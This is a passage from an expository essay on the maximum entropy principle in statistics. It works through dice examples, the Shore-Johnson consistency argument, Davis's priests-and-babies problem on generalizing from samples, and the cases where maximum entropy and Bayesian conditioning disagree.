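W = N! / (m₁! × m₂! × … × m₆!)

As N grows, (log W)/N approaches the entropy of the observed frequencies. Frequencies with entropy H therefore arise from roughly e^(N(H − H′)) times as many sequences as frequencies with entropy H′.

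The solution to the dice problem has an entropy of 1.61. The alternative that gives 6 a probability of 0.5 and every other face 0.1 has an entropy of 1.50. This difference means that in 1,000 tosses the first set of frequencies can arise in about 10^50 times as many ways as the second.

The physicist Jochen Rau, in *Statistical Mechanics in a Nutshell*, derives how closely the sequences cluster around the maximum. By his formula, about 95% of sequences of 1,000 tosses that average 4.5 have frequencies whose entropy is within 0.005 of the maximum. For 10,000 tosses, the margin is 0.0005.

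This argument gives every sequence the same weight, which is a natural starting point for a die. The same weighting defines Model B, under which no toss is evidence about any other. The argument shows which frequencies are typical among sequences with the right average. Someone who started by giving some sequences more weight than others, perhaps because they suspected the die was heavily loaded, could reach a different answer.

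The result also depends on whether the reasoner has included every relevant constraint. Jaynes imagines a Mr. A who knows two averages and a Mr. B who also knows a third. Both maximize entropy correctly. If the third average differs from what Mr. A's distribution predicts, an experiment will prove Mr. A wrong, and it might prove Mr. B wrong too if there is a fourth average that neither knows. Jaynes therefore claims only that the maximum entropy distribution is by far the most likely one to appear if the analysis includes all the constraints that actually operate. The user has to make sure that it does, and Jaynes says that nothing in the mathematics can check this.

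Even with the right constraints, the principle gives reliable predictions only for quantities to which it assigns a sharply peaked distribution. In the physics of gases and solids, these peaks have a relative width of around 10^−12, according to Jaynes, because the number of possible microscopic states is enormous. The principle can't reliably predict a single toss of a die, because the distribution over the results has no such peak.

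### The consistency argument

In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson published a justification that doesn't rely on counting. Earlier arguments had tried to show that entropy is the right measure of uncertainty. Shore and Johnson instead placed requirements on the method of inference itself, a change that Caticha (2021), in *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, considers their important contribution. Their requirements amount to the following:

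- The same information always leads to one distribution.
- Describing the problem in different coordinates makes no difference.
- It makes no difference whether the reasoner treats separate groups of possibilities one at a time or all together.
- It makes no difference whether the reasoner treats independent systems, with separate information about each, one at a time or jointly.

Shore and Johnson concluded that only maximizing Shannon's entropy satisfies all four. Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, a paper that first appeared in 1995, argues that such uniqueness proofs are either flawed or depend on unreasonably strong assumptions. A whole family of rules satisfies the reasonable part of the requirements. As *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* (2018) states the result, a reasoner may maximize

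(Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

for any positive number q. As q approaches 1, this gives the same answers as Shannon's entropy.

The dispute is about the last requirement, and two coins are enough to show why. Suppose we know that each coin has a probability of 0.7 of landing heads, but we have no information on whether the coins are connected. Here are the distributions for Shannon's entropy and for q = 2:

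| Rule | Both heads | Only first heads | Only second heads | Both tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| q = 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Both rows give each coin a 0.7 probability of heads. In the first row, the coins are independent. In the second row, learning that the first coin landed heads lowers the probability of heads for the other coin from 0.7 to 0.64.

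Knowing that the coins were independent would rule out the second row, and both rules would then give the first. More generally, the formula for any q multiplies across independent systems, so maximizing it jointly gives the same answer as maximizing it for each system separately. To single out Shannon's entropy, Shore and Johnson had to require the first row even when we don't know that the coins are independent. *When Shannon and Khinchin meet Shore and Johnson* (2019) calls this stronger condition "strong system independence". According to *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2023), Shore and Johnson introduced the extra assumption inadvertently.

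Defenders of Shannon's entropy reply that the other rules are worse. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) reports an argument by Steve Pressé and collaborators that some alternative entropies introduce biases that the data do not warrant. The second row looks like an example, since nothing we know about the coins suggests that heads on one should make heads on the other less likely. So independence may well be a sensible default, but having no information about a connection is different from knowing that there is none, and consistency alone does not require a reasoner to treat the two alike.

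Caticha defends the role of independence on practical grounds. Scientists could not study one part of the world if they had to take everything else into account, so a useful method should leave systems independent unless there is information about a correlation. But his criterion applies to systems that the reasoner already believes to be independent. His version of the method starts from a prior and changes it as little as the new constraints allow, so the reasoner must decide beforehand whether the systems are connected. Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, note that strongly correlated systems often violate strong system independence, and offer a guide to when to give up Shannon's formula. With the priests, the reasoner still has to decide whether one person's sex is evidence about another's.

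### Continuous quantities

Suppose we know only that the side of a square is between 0 and 1 meter long. A prior spread evenly over the length gives a probability of 1/2 that the side is shorter than half a meter. This is equivalent to the area being less than a quarter of a square meter, but a prior spread evenly over the area gives that a probability of 1/4. Replacing the sum in Shannon's formula with an integral doesn't remove the conflict, because the distribution that maximizes the integral also depends on whether we use the length or the area.

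Jaynes instead divides the range into small cells, applies the ordinary formula to them, and lets the cells shrink. This leads to

H = −∫ p(x) log [p(x)/m(x)] dx

where the background measure m(x) describes how densely the cells are packed around x. When we switch from length to area, p and m change in the same way, so the entropy stays the same. But someone has to supply m. If we know only the range of the quantity, the prior with the largest entropy is m itself, scaled to sum to 1. Jaynes acknowledged that this brings back the old problem of finding a prior for complete ignorance.

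His solution was to look for changes that turn the problem into an equivalent one, which he called *transformation groups*. Imagine two people counting random clicks from a detector, each with no idea of the time scale involved. Their watches run at different speeds, so a rate that the first person calls r is qr for the second. Let f be the first person's prior density and g the second's. Since they are describing the same clicks, f(r) must equal q × g(qr). But they are equally ignorant, so f and g must be the same function:

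f(r) = q × f(qr)

Setting r to 1 gives f(q) = f(1)/q, so the density is proportional to 1/r. Under this prior, a rate between 1 and 10 clicks per minute is as probable as one between 10 and 100. A uniform prior over r would make the second range ten times as probable as the first.

The integral of 1/r over all positive rates is infinite, so 1/r isn't a probability distribution. Jaynes uses it as the background measure and gets the actual prior by adding further information. For example, if we know that the rate is between 1 and 1,000 clicks per minute, maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/3 to each of the ranges 1 to 10, 10 to 100, and 100 to 1,000.

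Jaynes describes this as indifference between problems rather than between events, and here it singles out one background measure. But the reasoner must still list the changes that leave the problem the same. Jaynes says that "complete ignorance" is too vague to determine a prior without such a list, and that a list with too few changes determines the prior only in part, as the two symmetries did for the population of four.

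### Wolf's dice

The principle can also help improve a model when its predictions fail. Jaynes showed how, using data from the nineteenth-century Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf, who threw a pair of dice 20,000 times. Rau goes through Jaynes's analysis of one of the dice.

With no constraints, maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/6. The usual measure of misfit, *chi-squared*, is calculated by squaring the difference between the observed and predicted counts for each face, dividing by the predicted count, and summing over the faces. It should be around 5 for a fair die but was 271 for Wolf's. The probability that a fair die would produce a misfit at least that large is about 10^−56.

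Jaynes then considered how people make dice. The maker hollows out the spots, so the side with six spots loses the most ivory and the center of gravity shifts away from it. This should change the average roll. The maker also has trouble cutting a perfect cube, and the last dimension cut is likely to differ slightly from the other two. In Wolf's data, 3 and 4 came up less often than the other faces, which suggested that the die was a little too long between those two faces.

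Each imperfection supplies one constraint. The first fixes the average number of spots at the observed 3.5983, and the second fixes the combined frequency of 3 and 4 at the observed 0.2869. Maximizing entropy under both gives the last column:

| Face | Observed frequency | No constraints | Both constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16230 | 0.16667 | 0.16433 |
| 2 | 0.17245 | 0.16667 | 0.16963 |
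| 3 | 0.14485 | 0.16667 | 0.14117 |
| 4 | 0.14205 | 0.16667 | 0.14573 |
| 5 | 0.18175 | 0.16667 | 0.18656 |
| 6 | 0.19660 | 0.16667 | 0.19258 |
| Chi-squared | | 271 | 9 |

Neither constraint is enough alone. Chi-squared is about 199 with only the average number of spots and about 72 with only the frequency of 3 and 4, but it falls to 9 with both. Chance would produce a misfit at least that large about 2.5% of the time, so Rau suspects that the die had a further, very small imperfection.

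A model with five adjustable numbers could match all six frequencies exactly. Rau (2010), in *Inferring the Gibbs state of a small quantum system*, uses the rule of thumb that each extra constraint should reduce chi-squared by much more than about 10, the logarithm of the number of throws. Jaynes's two constraints reduce it by an average of 131 each, and three more would reduce it by only 3 each, so Rau keeps just the two.

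Jaynes could expect from how people cut dice that one dimension would be off, but he needed Wolf's results to tell which one. Still, he could not have learned from the frequencies alone to look at opposite faces together or to expect an effect proportional to the number of spots. Rau concludes that statistical analysis can compare proposed sets of constraints but "cannot replace the creative act" of proposing them.

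Wolf's 20,000 throws also showed clearly that the fair-die model fit the data badly. The online essay *Wolf's Dice* compares a fair die with one whose faces have unknown chances, and finds that the data would overwhelm even a thousand-to-one prior preference for the fair die. Someone who has seen three photographs has no comparable evidence that a model fits badly.

Jaynes thought the principle was most useful when its predictions failed, and his biggest example came from physics. By 1900, physicists knew that the distributions J. Willard Gibbs had derived, which maximize entropy for a given average energy, gave wrong values for the heat capacities of real materials. The measured entropy was always lower than predicted, a sign that some constraint was missing. Over the following years, Planck, Einstein, Debye and Bohr worked out that the missing constraint was that energy comes only in discrete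 levels. The failed predictions showed that the classical description was incomplete, but physicists had to develop quantum theory to find out what it lacked.

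## Maximum entropy applied to the priests and the babies

Davis discusses maximum entropy in only a few sentences. If each person's sex is a separate random variable, the principle yields Model B, which is absurd for the priests. Davis allows that someone might "contrive a system of random variables" that yields Model A, but sees no way for maximum entropy to pick Model A for the priests and Model B for the babies. However, Davis doesn't try adding constraints, which is how someone using the principle includes what they know.

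### Without constraints

With no constraints, maximum entropy gives every possibility on the list the same probability, so the model depends on which possibilities are listed. If the list contains every sequence of n sexes, each sequence gets a probability of 2^−n, which is Model B. If it contains only the possible numbers of males, each number gets 1/(n+1). Dividing each number's probability equally among the sequences with that many males then gives the same probabilities as the flat prior on the fraction of males.

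Each of these priors has the larger entropy on its own list, as the population of four shows:

| Prior | Entropy over the 16 sequences | Entropy over the 5 counts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sequences | 2.77 | 1.41 |
| Equal counts | 2.52 | 1.61 |

The two columns differ by the average logarithm of the number of arrangements. The count "four males" has one arrangement and adds nothing to that average, while "two males" has six and adds the most. With 400,000 priests, the logarithm is still 0 for "all male" but about 277,000 for an even split. The entropy over counts is at most about 13, so maximizing entropy over sequences puts nearly all the probability close to an even split, even though this gives the counts very unequal probabilities.

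Carnap had already studied both priors as measures for inductive logic. He preferred to give every count equal probability, because giving every sequence equal probability prevents learning from experience. This is a good reason for his choice, but it is unrelated to entropy.

Both measures belong to a family of prediction rules that Johnson and Carnap found independently. The family has an adjustable number c, which is 1 for equal counts and infinite for equal sequences. At the other extreme, where c is 0, a single photograph of a man would make the reasoner certain that the next priest is a man. The philosopher Jon Williamson (2023) complains in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?* that Carnap gave little guidance on which value to use.

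### A constraint for the priests

Suppose someone thinks it quite possible that the priesthood is open to only one sex. A constraint can express this by giving "all male" and "all female" probability p each. Jaynes would accept this as testable information, since his examples include a quantity having at least a 90% probability of being greater than 10. The usual method also applies, because the probability of a statement is the average of a quantity that equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

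We start with the list of counts. The two extreme counts get probability p each. The constraint does not distinguish among the other n − 1 counts, so maximizing entropy divides the remaining 1 − 2p equally among them. This is a finite-population version of Model A.

On the list of sequences, the all-male and all-female sequences get p each, and the other 2^n − 2 sequences share the rest equally. After k photographs of men, only about one in 2^k of these mixed sequences is still possible, so

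P(Φ | k males) = p / [p + (1 − 2p) × 2^−k]

(For a finite population the factor 2^−k is very slightly too large, but with 400,000 priests the difference is negligible.) Here are the results for p = 0.1:

| Male photographs seen | Counts: all male | Sequences: all male | Counts: next one male | Sequences: next one male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
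| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 11 | 0.60 | 0.996 | 0.97 | 0.998 |

So even Davis's own random variables lead to rapid generalization once we add the constraint. In nearly all the mixed sequences, about half the priests are women, so each photograph of a man roughly halves the odds of a mixed priesthood against an all-male one. The odds start at 8 to 1 and fall to 1 to 1 after three photographs. In the version with counts, a priesthood that is 95% male has the same initial probability as one that is 50% male, and a short run of men is only weak evidence against the 95% male one. Since Davis found Model A somewhat slow, the version with sequences might look like an improvement.

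However, it fails badly at the first exception. Suppose that 999 photographs show men and the thousandth shows a woman. Both lumps of probability are now gone. In the version with counts, the next priest is male with probability 1000/1002. In the version with sequences, only the equally weighted mixed sequences remain, so the 999 men no longer affect the probability, which falls from almost 1 to 1/2.

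Williamson gives an example with the same structure for an infinite class of things. The only premise is that there is a 0.7 probability that everything in the class has some property. Maximizing entropy gives 0.7 to "all have it" and spreads the other 0.3 evenly over the possible sequences of having and lacking the property. The probability that the first thing has the property is therefore 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85.

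The premise has to include the 0.7 explicitly. Williamson reports a theorem that if the premises are consistent and concern only particular individuals, such as "the first three priests are male", maximizing entropy gives every general statement that names no individual a probability of 0 or 1. "All priests are male" gets 0 if there are infinitely many priests, no matter how many male priests the premises include.

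Even with a vaguer premise, a person who maximizes entropy quickly learns that most priests are men but practically never concludes that all of them are. Suppose the person says only that two priests picked at random have a probability of 0.82 of being the same sex. Maximizing entropy over the list of sequences then makes the fraction of men close to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Three photographs of men nearly rule out the lower value, and the next priest is male with a probability of about 0.90. But the initial probability that all 400,000 are male is a decimal point followed by more than 13,000 zeros.

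### A constraint for the babies

We may know that boys make up about 51% of Brazilian births. We can express this by requiring the expected fraction of boys to be 0.51. The exponential form from the dice problem, applied to the list of sequences, makes the probability of a sequence with m boys proportional to e^(λm), where λ is the multiplier. Each boy contributes one factor of e^λ, whatever the sexes of the others, so the births are independent. Setting λ = log(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04, meets the requirement and gives each baby a probability of 0.51 of being a boy.

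This is Model B with a slightly biased coin. The probability that all five million babies are boys starts with about 1.46 million zeros after the decimal point, compared with about 1.51 million for a fair coin. Each photograph of a boy roughly doubles that probability but leaves the probability that the next baby is a boy at 0.51.

The same constraint has a very different effect when applied to the list of counts. The factor e^(λm) now multiplies equal probabilities for the counts, and a slight tilt is enough to move the average from 0.50 to 0.51. The prior on the fraction of boys remains almost flat, so after three boys, the probability that the next baby is a boy is 0.80. An average of 0.51 does not specify how far the fraction might be from 0.51.

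Most people know something about that too, because the fraction is much the same in every large population. So let us also require its standard deviation to be at most 0.01. On the list of sequences this changes nothing, since independent births already keep the standard deviation down to about 0.0002. On the list of counts, it replaces the nearly flat prior with a narrow bell curve around 0.51. The table gives the probability that the next baby is a boy:

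| Boys seen so far | Sequences, average 0.51 | Counts, average 0.51 | Counts, average 0.51 and narrow spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 11 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.999 | 0.66 |

With both constraints, the two lists agree for short runs and differ only after hundreds of photographs. The last column then seems more sensible because it lets the reasoner begin to doubt the usual birth ratio.

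### Whether anything settles the list

Teddy Seidenfeld proved in 1986 that the maximum entropy distribution can change with the *algebra of possibilities*, meaning the set of distinctions a reasoner draws, even when the empirical constraints stay the same. In both experiments, the probabilities after three photographs depend on the algebra. With p = 0.1 for the priests, the probability of "all male" is 0.33 or 0.50. With an average of 0.51 for the babies, the probability that the next baby is a boy is 0.80 or 0.51. Seidenfeld concluded that the old problems with the principle of indifference also affect maximum entropy.

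Defenders of maximum entropy can answer that every ambitious method has this problem. In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, Halpern and Koller prove that a method that ignores irrelevant information and never depends on how a situation is described can do little more than deductive logic. Such a method can't include even a weak default assumption of independence. They therefore construct methods whose answers stay the same under a limited class of redescriptions. This is a fair defence of maximum entropy against its rivals, but a reasoner still has to decide which redescriptions should leave the answer unchanged.

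Williamson proposes taking the list from the reasoner's language. Languages develop to help people describe the world and reason about it efficiently, so they contain implicit evidence about it. For the priests, this suggests a list of sequences, because "all priests are male" builds on simpler sentences of the form "this priest is male". But "all the babies are male" is built the same way, so if the language determines the list, both experiments use the same one, and any difference between the models must come from the constraints.

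A reasoner could instead apply maximum entropy to counts for the priests and to sequences for the babies, with no constraints. The obvious reason would be that one priest's sex is evidence about another's, while one baby's sex is not, but the prior model was supposed to provide that judgment.

Supporters of the principle disagree about which distribution's entropy to maximize. According to *Invariant Equivocation*, Williamson adopts the probability function with the greatest entropy among those that fit the evidence. Masterton instead maximizes the entropy of a distribution over probability functions and adopts the average function, much as van Enk did with the chances of a die. The two proposals agree for the priests once the list is fixed, because the constraint treats all the mixed sequences alike. They may disagree for the babies, where the constraint fixes an average.

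### The objective Bayesian reply

Objective Bayesians, who hold that a person's information should determine their probabilities, can reply that Davis's test was unfair. Davis gave the principle no information about priests or babies and then objected that it did not distinguish them. By Jaynes's requirement about equal states of knowledge, the same inputs should lead to the same model, and the principle would be seriously flawed if they did not.

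Davis's judgment that the experiments call for different models also depends on knowledge. Someone who had no idea how people become priests or what determines a baby's sex would have no reason to generalize from one set of photographs and not from the other. Most people do have a reason, and leaving it out is a mistake in applying the principle. Jaynes describes a statistician who knows that a quantity is at most 6 but omits this from the calculation, and who then estimates the quantity at 8, with a 90% interval from 7 to 9. The error comes from the omission, not the arithmetic. In the same way, someone who arrives at Model B for the priests has left out the fact that some religious offices are open to only one sex.

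Williamson also draws a comparison with deductive logic, where finding suitable premises, including implicit ones, can take a great deal of work. Logicians normally assume that someone has already done it. In Williamson's view, Carnap went wrong by trying to build learning from experience into the logic itself. Williamson (2011) likewise defends the original interpretation of a reasoner's probabilities before any evidence, arguing that a theory of partial entailment needs them, and looks for learning at another step.

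In Williamson's later account, a reasoner uses a sample to constrain the probability for the next case. They find the narrowest *confidence interval* for the true rate that they are prepared to accept, require the probability to lie in that interval, and then maximize entropy. For k photographs that all show men, a 95% interval runs from 0.05^(1/k) to 1. After three photographs, the interval starts at 0.37 and includes 1/2, so maximizing entropy leaves the probability that the next priest is a man at 1/2. After eleven, the interval starts at 0.76, which becomes the probability that the next priest is a man.

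The reasoner chooses the confidence level, and an 80% interval would already give a probability of 0.58 after three photographs. The intervals are also the same for babies and priests, unless the reasoner has other relevant information, such as the usual birth ratio. Because this method sets a separate constraint for each unseen priest, the probability that all of them are male stays negligible after eleven photographs.

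### What remains of Davis's claim

Davis's claim is too strong if taken literally. A constraint on the two extreme cases, with entropy over counts, leads to Model A for the priests. A constraint on the birth ratio, with entropy over sequences, leads to something very close to Model B for the babies. In Model A, the reasoner supplies only one number, p, and the principle determines the probabilities of the 399,999 counts between the two extremes.

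But p also distinguishes the two experiments. Before showing any photographs, Davis's experimenter asks how likely it is that all priests are male, and the constraint only restates the subject's answer. If we use p = 0.1 for the babies too, the calculation still works, and three photographs raise the probability of an all-boy year to 0.33 or 0.50. The entropy formula does not show that this is a mistake. Jaynes would want p to come from facts rather than opinion, as when an engineer judges a machine's reliability by calculating stresses and wear. The principle could use such facts about priests, but someone would have to supply them.

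The principle also doesn't help much if the person gives only a range for p. Suppose they say that each extreme case has a probability of at least 0.1. Without this constraint, maximizing entropy would give each extreme far less than 0.1 on either list, so with it, each gets exactly 0.1. Similarly, if they set the minimum at 0.0001, each gets exactly 0.0001. With p = 0.1, "all priests are male" reaches a probability of one half after three photographs on the list of sequences and after seven on the list of counts. With p = 0.0001, it takes 14 photographs on the first list and nearly 10,000 on the second.

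## Where maximum entropy and conditioning give different answers

So far, we have used maximum entropy to turn a constraint into a prior, and conditioning to revise that prior after each photograph. But we could use either method for some information. If we learn that a die has a long-run average of 2.5, we can impose that average as a constraint, or we can start with a prior over many possible dice and condition on the average. Jaynes requires that every way of reaching a conclusion give the same number, so the two methods should agree here if they belong to one system.

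### A die with three faces

Suppose a die has three faces, marked 1, 2 and 3. With no other information, each face has a probability of 1/3 and the expected average is 2. Then we learn that the average is 2.5.

As in Jaynes's dice problem, the maximum entropy solution makes each face the same multiple of the one before. The probabilities are therefore proportional to 1, x and x², and the average is right when

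(1 + 2x + 3x²) / (1 + x + x²) = 2.5

This simplifies to x² − x − 3 = 0, so x is about 2.303. The three probabilities are 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616.

To condition instead, we need a prior over the die's possible biases. Let it be flat, so that every set of three chances adding up to 1 is equally probable. Write t for the chance of a 2. An average of 2.5 means that the chance of a 3 exceeds the chance of a 1 by one half, so the three chances are 1/4 − t/2, t and 3/4 − t/2. The value of t can be anything from 0 to 1/2, since a larger t would make the chance of a 1 negative. The prior is even along this range, so the expected value of t is 1/4, and the probabilities for a toss are 0.125, 0.250 and 0.625. (An average of exactly 2.5 had a prior probability of zero, so strictly we condition on a thin band of averages around 2.5 and let it shrink.)

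For an average of 2.5 the two answers are close enough that nobody would care much. For averages near 2 they are far apart:

| Average | Maximum entropy: chance of a 2 | Conditioning the flat prior: chance of a 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 1.75 or 2.25 | 0.318 | 0.375 |
| 1.5 or 2.5 | 0.268 | 0.250 |
| 1.25 or 2.75 | 0.174 | 0.125 |
| 1 or 3 | 0 | 0 |

If a three-sided die has an average of 2, its probability of showing a 2 can be anything from 0 to 1. Conditioning the flat prior on that average therefore raises the probability of a 2 from 1/3 to 1/2, whereas maximum entropy leaves all three faces at 1/3.

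In 1971 the philosophers Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued that no reasonable prior, flat or otherwise, would remove the disagreement.

### The face that can only lose

Their argument relies on a consequence of the product and sum rules. If a reasoner will learn the average and condition on it, the present probability of a 2 must equal the mean of the probabilities the reasoner might hold afterwards, each weighted by the probability of learning the corresponding average. The flat prior makes averages near 2 more probable than extreme ones, and with those weights the mean of the table's last column is exactly 1/3, as required.

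Maximum entropy gives the middle face a probability of x/(1 + x + x²), or 1/(1 + x + 1/x). The sum x + 1/x is at least 2, and equals 2 only when x is 1, which is when the average is 2. So the middle face gets 1/3 at that average and less at every other. With the flat prior's weights, the mean of the maximum entropy column is 0.29. The mean is 0.24 if all averages from 1 to 3 are equally probable, and 1/3 only if the reasoner is already certain that the average will be 2.

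Friedman (1973) objects in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes* that this probability can never go up and will almost surely go down, so it must have been too high initially. A bookmaker could exploit the mistake. Suppose the reasoner trades bets at their expected value and pays $33.33 for a ticket that pays $100 if the next toss shows a 2. If the average turns out to be 2.5, the bookmaker buys the ticket back for $26.76. The bookmaker breaks even if the average is 2 and profits otherwise.

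In Friedman and Shimony's original example, a physical system has several energy levels, and the same reasoning implies that someone who knows nothing about the system must be certain that it is infinitely hot. Shimony extended the argument to ordinary dice in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities* (1973). On a six-sided die, maximum entropy makes a roll of 1 or 6 more probable than a roll of 3 or 4 whenever the average differs from 3.5. For Jaynes's average of 4.5, the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.28. A mixture of maximum entropy distributions with averages other than 3.5 therefore cannot give all six faces the same probability.

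Tribus and Motroni, among the first defenders of maximum entropy, denied that there was a problem. Their *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"* replied that "the expected value is the midpoint" and "I have no reason to choose one value over another" lead to the same distribution because they mean the same thing. Friedman answered that the first statement should convey positive information about the average, while the second expresses a lack of it. That seems right. Someone who has never seen a three-sided die tossed and someone who has watched it average 2 for a year may both give each face a probability of 1/3, but only the person who watched has grounds for confidence about the average.

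### When the two methods agree

Teddy Seidenfeld's 1986 paper, which also showed how maximum entropy depends on the list of possibilities, worked out when the methods agree. Williamson (2009), in *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism*, restates the result. Maximizing entropy afresh gives the same answer as conditioning the old maximum entropy distribution if:

- the evidence is an event on the original list of possibilities;
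- learning it imposes no constraint except that this event now has a probability of 1;
- the old and new constraints are consistent with one another;
- the conditioned distribution still satisfies the old constraints.

The last condition fails more easily than one might expect. In an example of Seidenfeld's, we know that a six-sided die has an expected score of 3.5 and then learn that a toss came out even. Conditioning gives 2, 4 and 6 a probability of 1/3 each, which raises the expected score to 4. If we keep the expected score at 3.5, maximum entropy gives them probabilities of 0.47, 0.32 and 0.22.

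The constraint that led to Model A has the same problem. It gave "all priests are male" a probability of 0.1, and conditioning on one photograph of a man raised this to 0.2. A person who kept the constraint and maximized entropy again would leave the probability at 0.1 after any number of photographs. The matching constraint on "all female" would contradict the first photograph. To learn from the photographs, the person has to treat the constraint as describing their beliefs before seeing them, and then drop it. The entropy formula does not specify which constraints to drop.

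Seidenfeld also proved that no exchangeable prior over repeated tosses can produce Jaynes's answers to the dice problem by conditioning. A short argument shows why for the three-sided die. Suppose that each face starts at probability 1/3 and that, after N tosses, the probabilities for the next toss are always the maximum entropy ones for the observed average. By Friedman and Shimony's argument, the reasoner must be certain that the first N tosses will average exactly 2. By exchangeability, the same holds for any N of the first N + 1 tosses. The total is therefore the same whichever toss is left out, so all the tosses must be equal. Since they average 2, every toss must show a 2, which contradicts the starting probability of 1/3.

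Another of Seidenfeld's results concerns news about odds. The standard example is Bas van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin problem, from 1981. A soldier lands in one of four areas, two held by the Red army and two by the Blue, and gives each a probability of 1/4. She then learns that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the first Red area. Maximum entropy lowers the probability that she is in Red territory from 0.50 to about 0.47. That probability would also fall if the odds favored the second Red area, and like the probability of the die's middle face, it can never rise.

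Williamson replies that the method is meant to spread probability evenly over the four areas, and that expecting it to preserve the balance between Red and Blue begs the question. This accounts for the 0.47, but not for why someone who knows that any news of this kind will lower a probability should wait for the news before lowering it.

### Observed averages and expected values

In these examples the reasoner learns an expected value directly. People who toss real dice observe the average of a certain number of tosses and need a rule for turning it into a constraint. Jaynes set the expected value equal to the observed average. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, finds Jaynes's argument for this rule unsatisfactory and points out that other rules lead to very different probabilities. For example, suppose ten tosses of the three-sided die average 2.5,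 and our rule requires only that the expected value lie within 0.4 of that. Maximum entropy then picks 2.1, the permitted value closest to 2, the expected value for a fair die. The probabilities become 0.285, 0.331 and 0.385, compared with 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616 under Jaynes's rule.

According to Uffink, whether maximum entropy conflicts with conditioning depends crucially on which rule we choose. But some alternative rules don't remove the conflict. Friedman considered constraints that place the expected value in an interval. If the interval includes the midpoint, maximum entropy gives every face the same probability. Otherwise, it sets the expected value to the end of the interval nearest the midpoint. In either case, the probability of the middle face can't rise above its value under the even spread.

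Conditioning does not require such a rule, because "ten tosses averaged 2.5" is an event. It can happen in three ways: five 2s and five 3s; one 1, three 2s and six 3s; or two 1s, one 2 and seven 3s. Under the flat prior over biases, these are equally probable, and the probabilities of a 1, 2 or 3 on the eleventh toss are 2/13, 4/13 and 7/13. The expected score is 2.38, below the observed 2.5, because ten tosses are not enough to fully outweigh the prior. A commenter on the online essay *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* recommends this kind of calculation as the correct one in Bayesian theory and calls it very different from constrained optimization.

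Defenders of maximum entropy can accept much of this. Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, warns that an observed average approximates an expected value only in large samples, and that Jaynes's argument ignored the prior's contribution in small ones. Caticha adds that anyone who knows the individual results could average their squares or cubes instead. Data alone give the reasoner no grounds for choosing which of these averages to use as a constraint, so the reasoner cannot apply the method.

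### Conditioning on very long sequences

Conditioning does lead to the maximum entropy answer for one prior, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms described in 1985, building on earlier mathematical work. This prior covers sequences of N tosses instead of a single toss, and it gives every possible sequence the same probability. One then conditions on the average of the whole sequence being 2.5.

For example, with ten tosses, the three combinations above can occur in 252, 840 and 360 different orders. If we weight the combinations by these numbers, a toss picked at random from the ten shows a 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.107, 0.285 and 0.607 respectively. As N grows, these probabilities approach the maximum entropy solution, as Jaynes's counting argument implies.

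| Method and information | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy, expected value 2.5 | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 |
| Flat prior over biases, expected value 2.5 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.625 |
| Flat prior over biases, ten tosses averaged 2.5: eleventh toss | 0.154 | 0.308 | 0.538 |
| Equally probable sequences, ten tosses averaged 2.5: one of the ten | 0.107 | 0.285 | 0.607 |
| Equally probable sequences, ten tosses averaged 2.5: eleventh toss | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

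The last row shows the drawback of this agreement. Treating all sequences as equally probable makes the tosses independent, so the average of ten tosses gives information only about those ten. This is Model B for a three-sided die. Applied to the priests, it would let someone who learns that 90% of all priests are men give each priest a probability of 0.9 of being male. But the same person would learn nothing about the remaining priests from a thousand photographs. With this model, someone can use Cox's theorem, conditioning and maximum entropy as one system, but can never generalize from a sample.

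Friedman and Shimony's certainty about the average also arises here, since the average of a long enough sequence of independent tosses of a fair die is practically certain to be close to 2. The physicist Arthur Hobson accepted this in 1972 and thought it harmless. He wrote that a prediction with a probability of 1 is only the best one can make from the given data, and can still be wrong if the data omit something important.

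Shimony replied that every die has a center of mass, and if it is closer to one face, the opposite face comes up more often. The long-run average matches that of a fair die only if the center of mass lies within a small part of the die's volume. Someone who knows nothing about how the die was weighted could be certain of that average only by giving the rest of the volume a probability of zero. Shimony also objected that having no information about a link between the tosses doesn't justify being nearly certain that there is none, and noted that Carnap had already rejected this prior.

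Yu (2025) defends Skyrms in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space*. To condition on an average, a reasoner must enlarge the list of faces so that the average becomes an event, and every way of enlarging it brings in some prior over the averages. Yu describes how fixing any two of these restricts the third: the prior over the faces, the rule for responding to news, and the prior over what the news will be. For instance, a reasoner who wants every average to be equally probable must give up either the uniform prior over the faces or the maximum entropy rule. Yu argues that if such restrictions are a fault, every method of enlarging the list has it. In an infinite space, an event with probability zero is not necessarily impossible, so the reasoner can still respond to surprising news.

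Yu is right that every enlargement implies a prior over the averages, but some of these priors are much easier to accept than others. The flat prior over biases, which Yu also discusses, gives a probability of 1/8 to a long-run average above 2.5. If all sequences are equally probable, the chance that 1,000 tosses average at least 2.5 is about 10^−87. Yu regards this concentration on a single value as extreme but not different in kind from other restrictions. But the difference in degree matters a great deal to someone who has just picked up an unfamiliar die.

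### Supposing instead of learning

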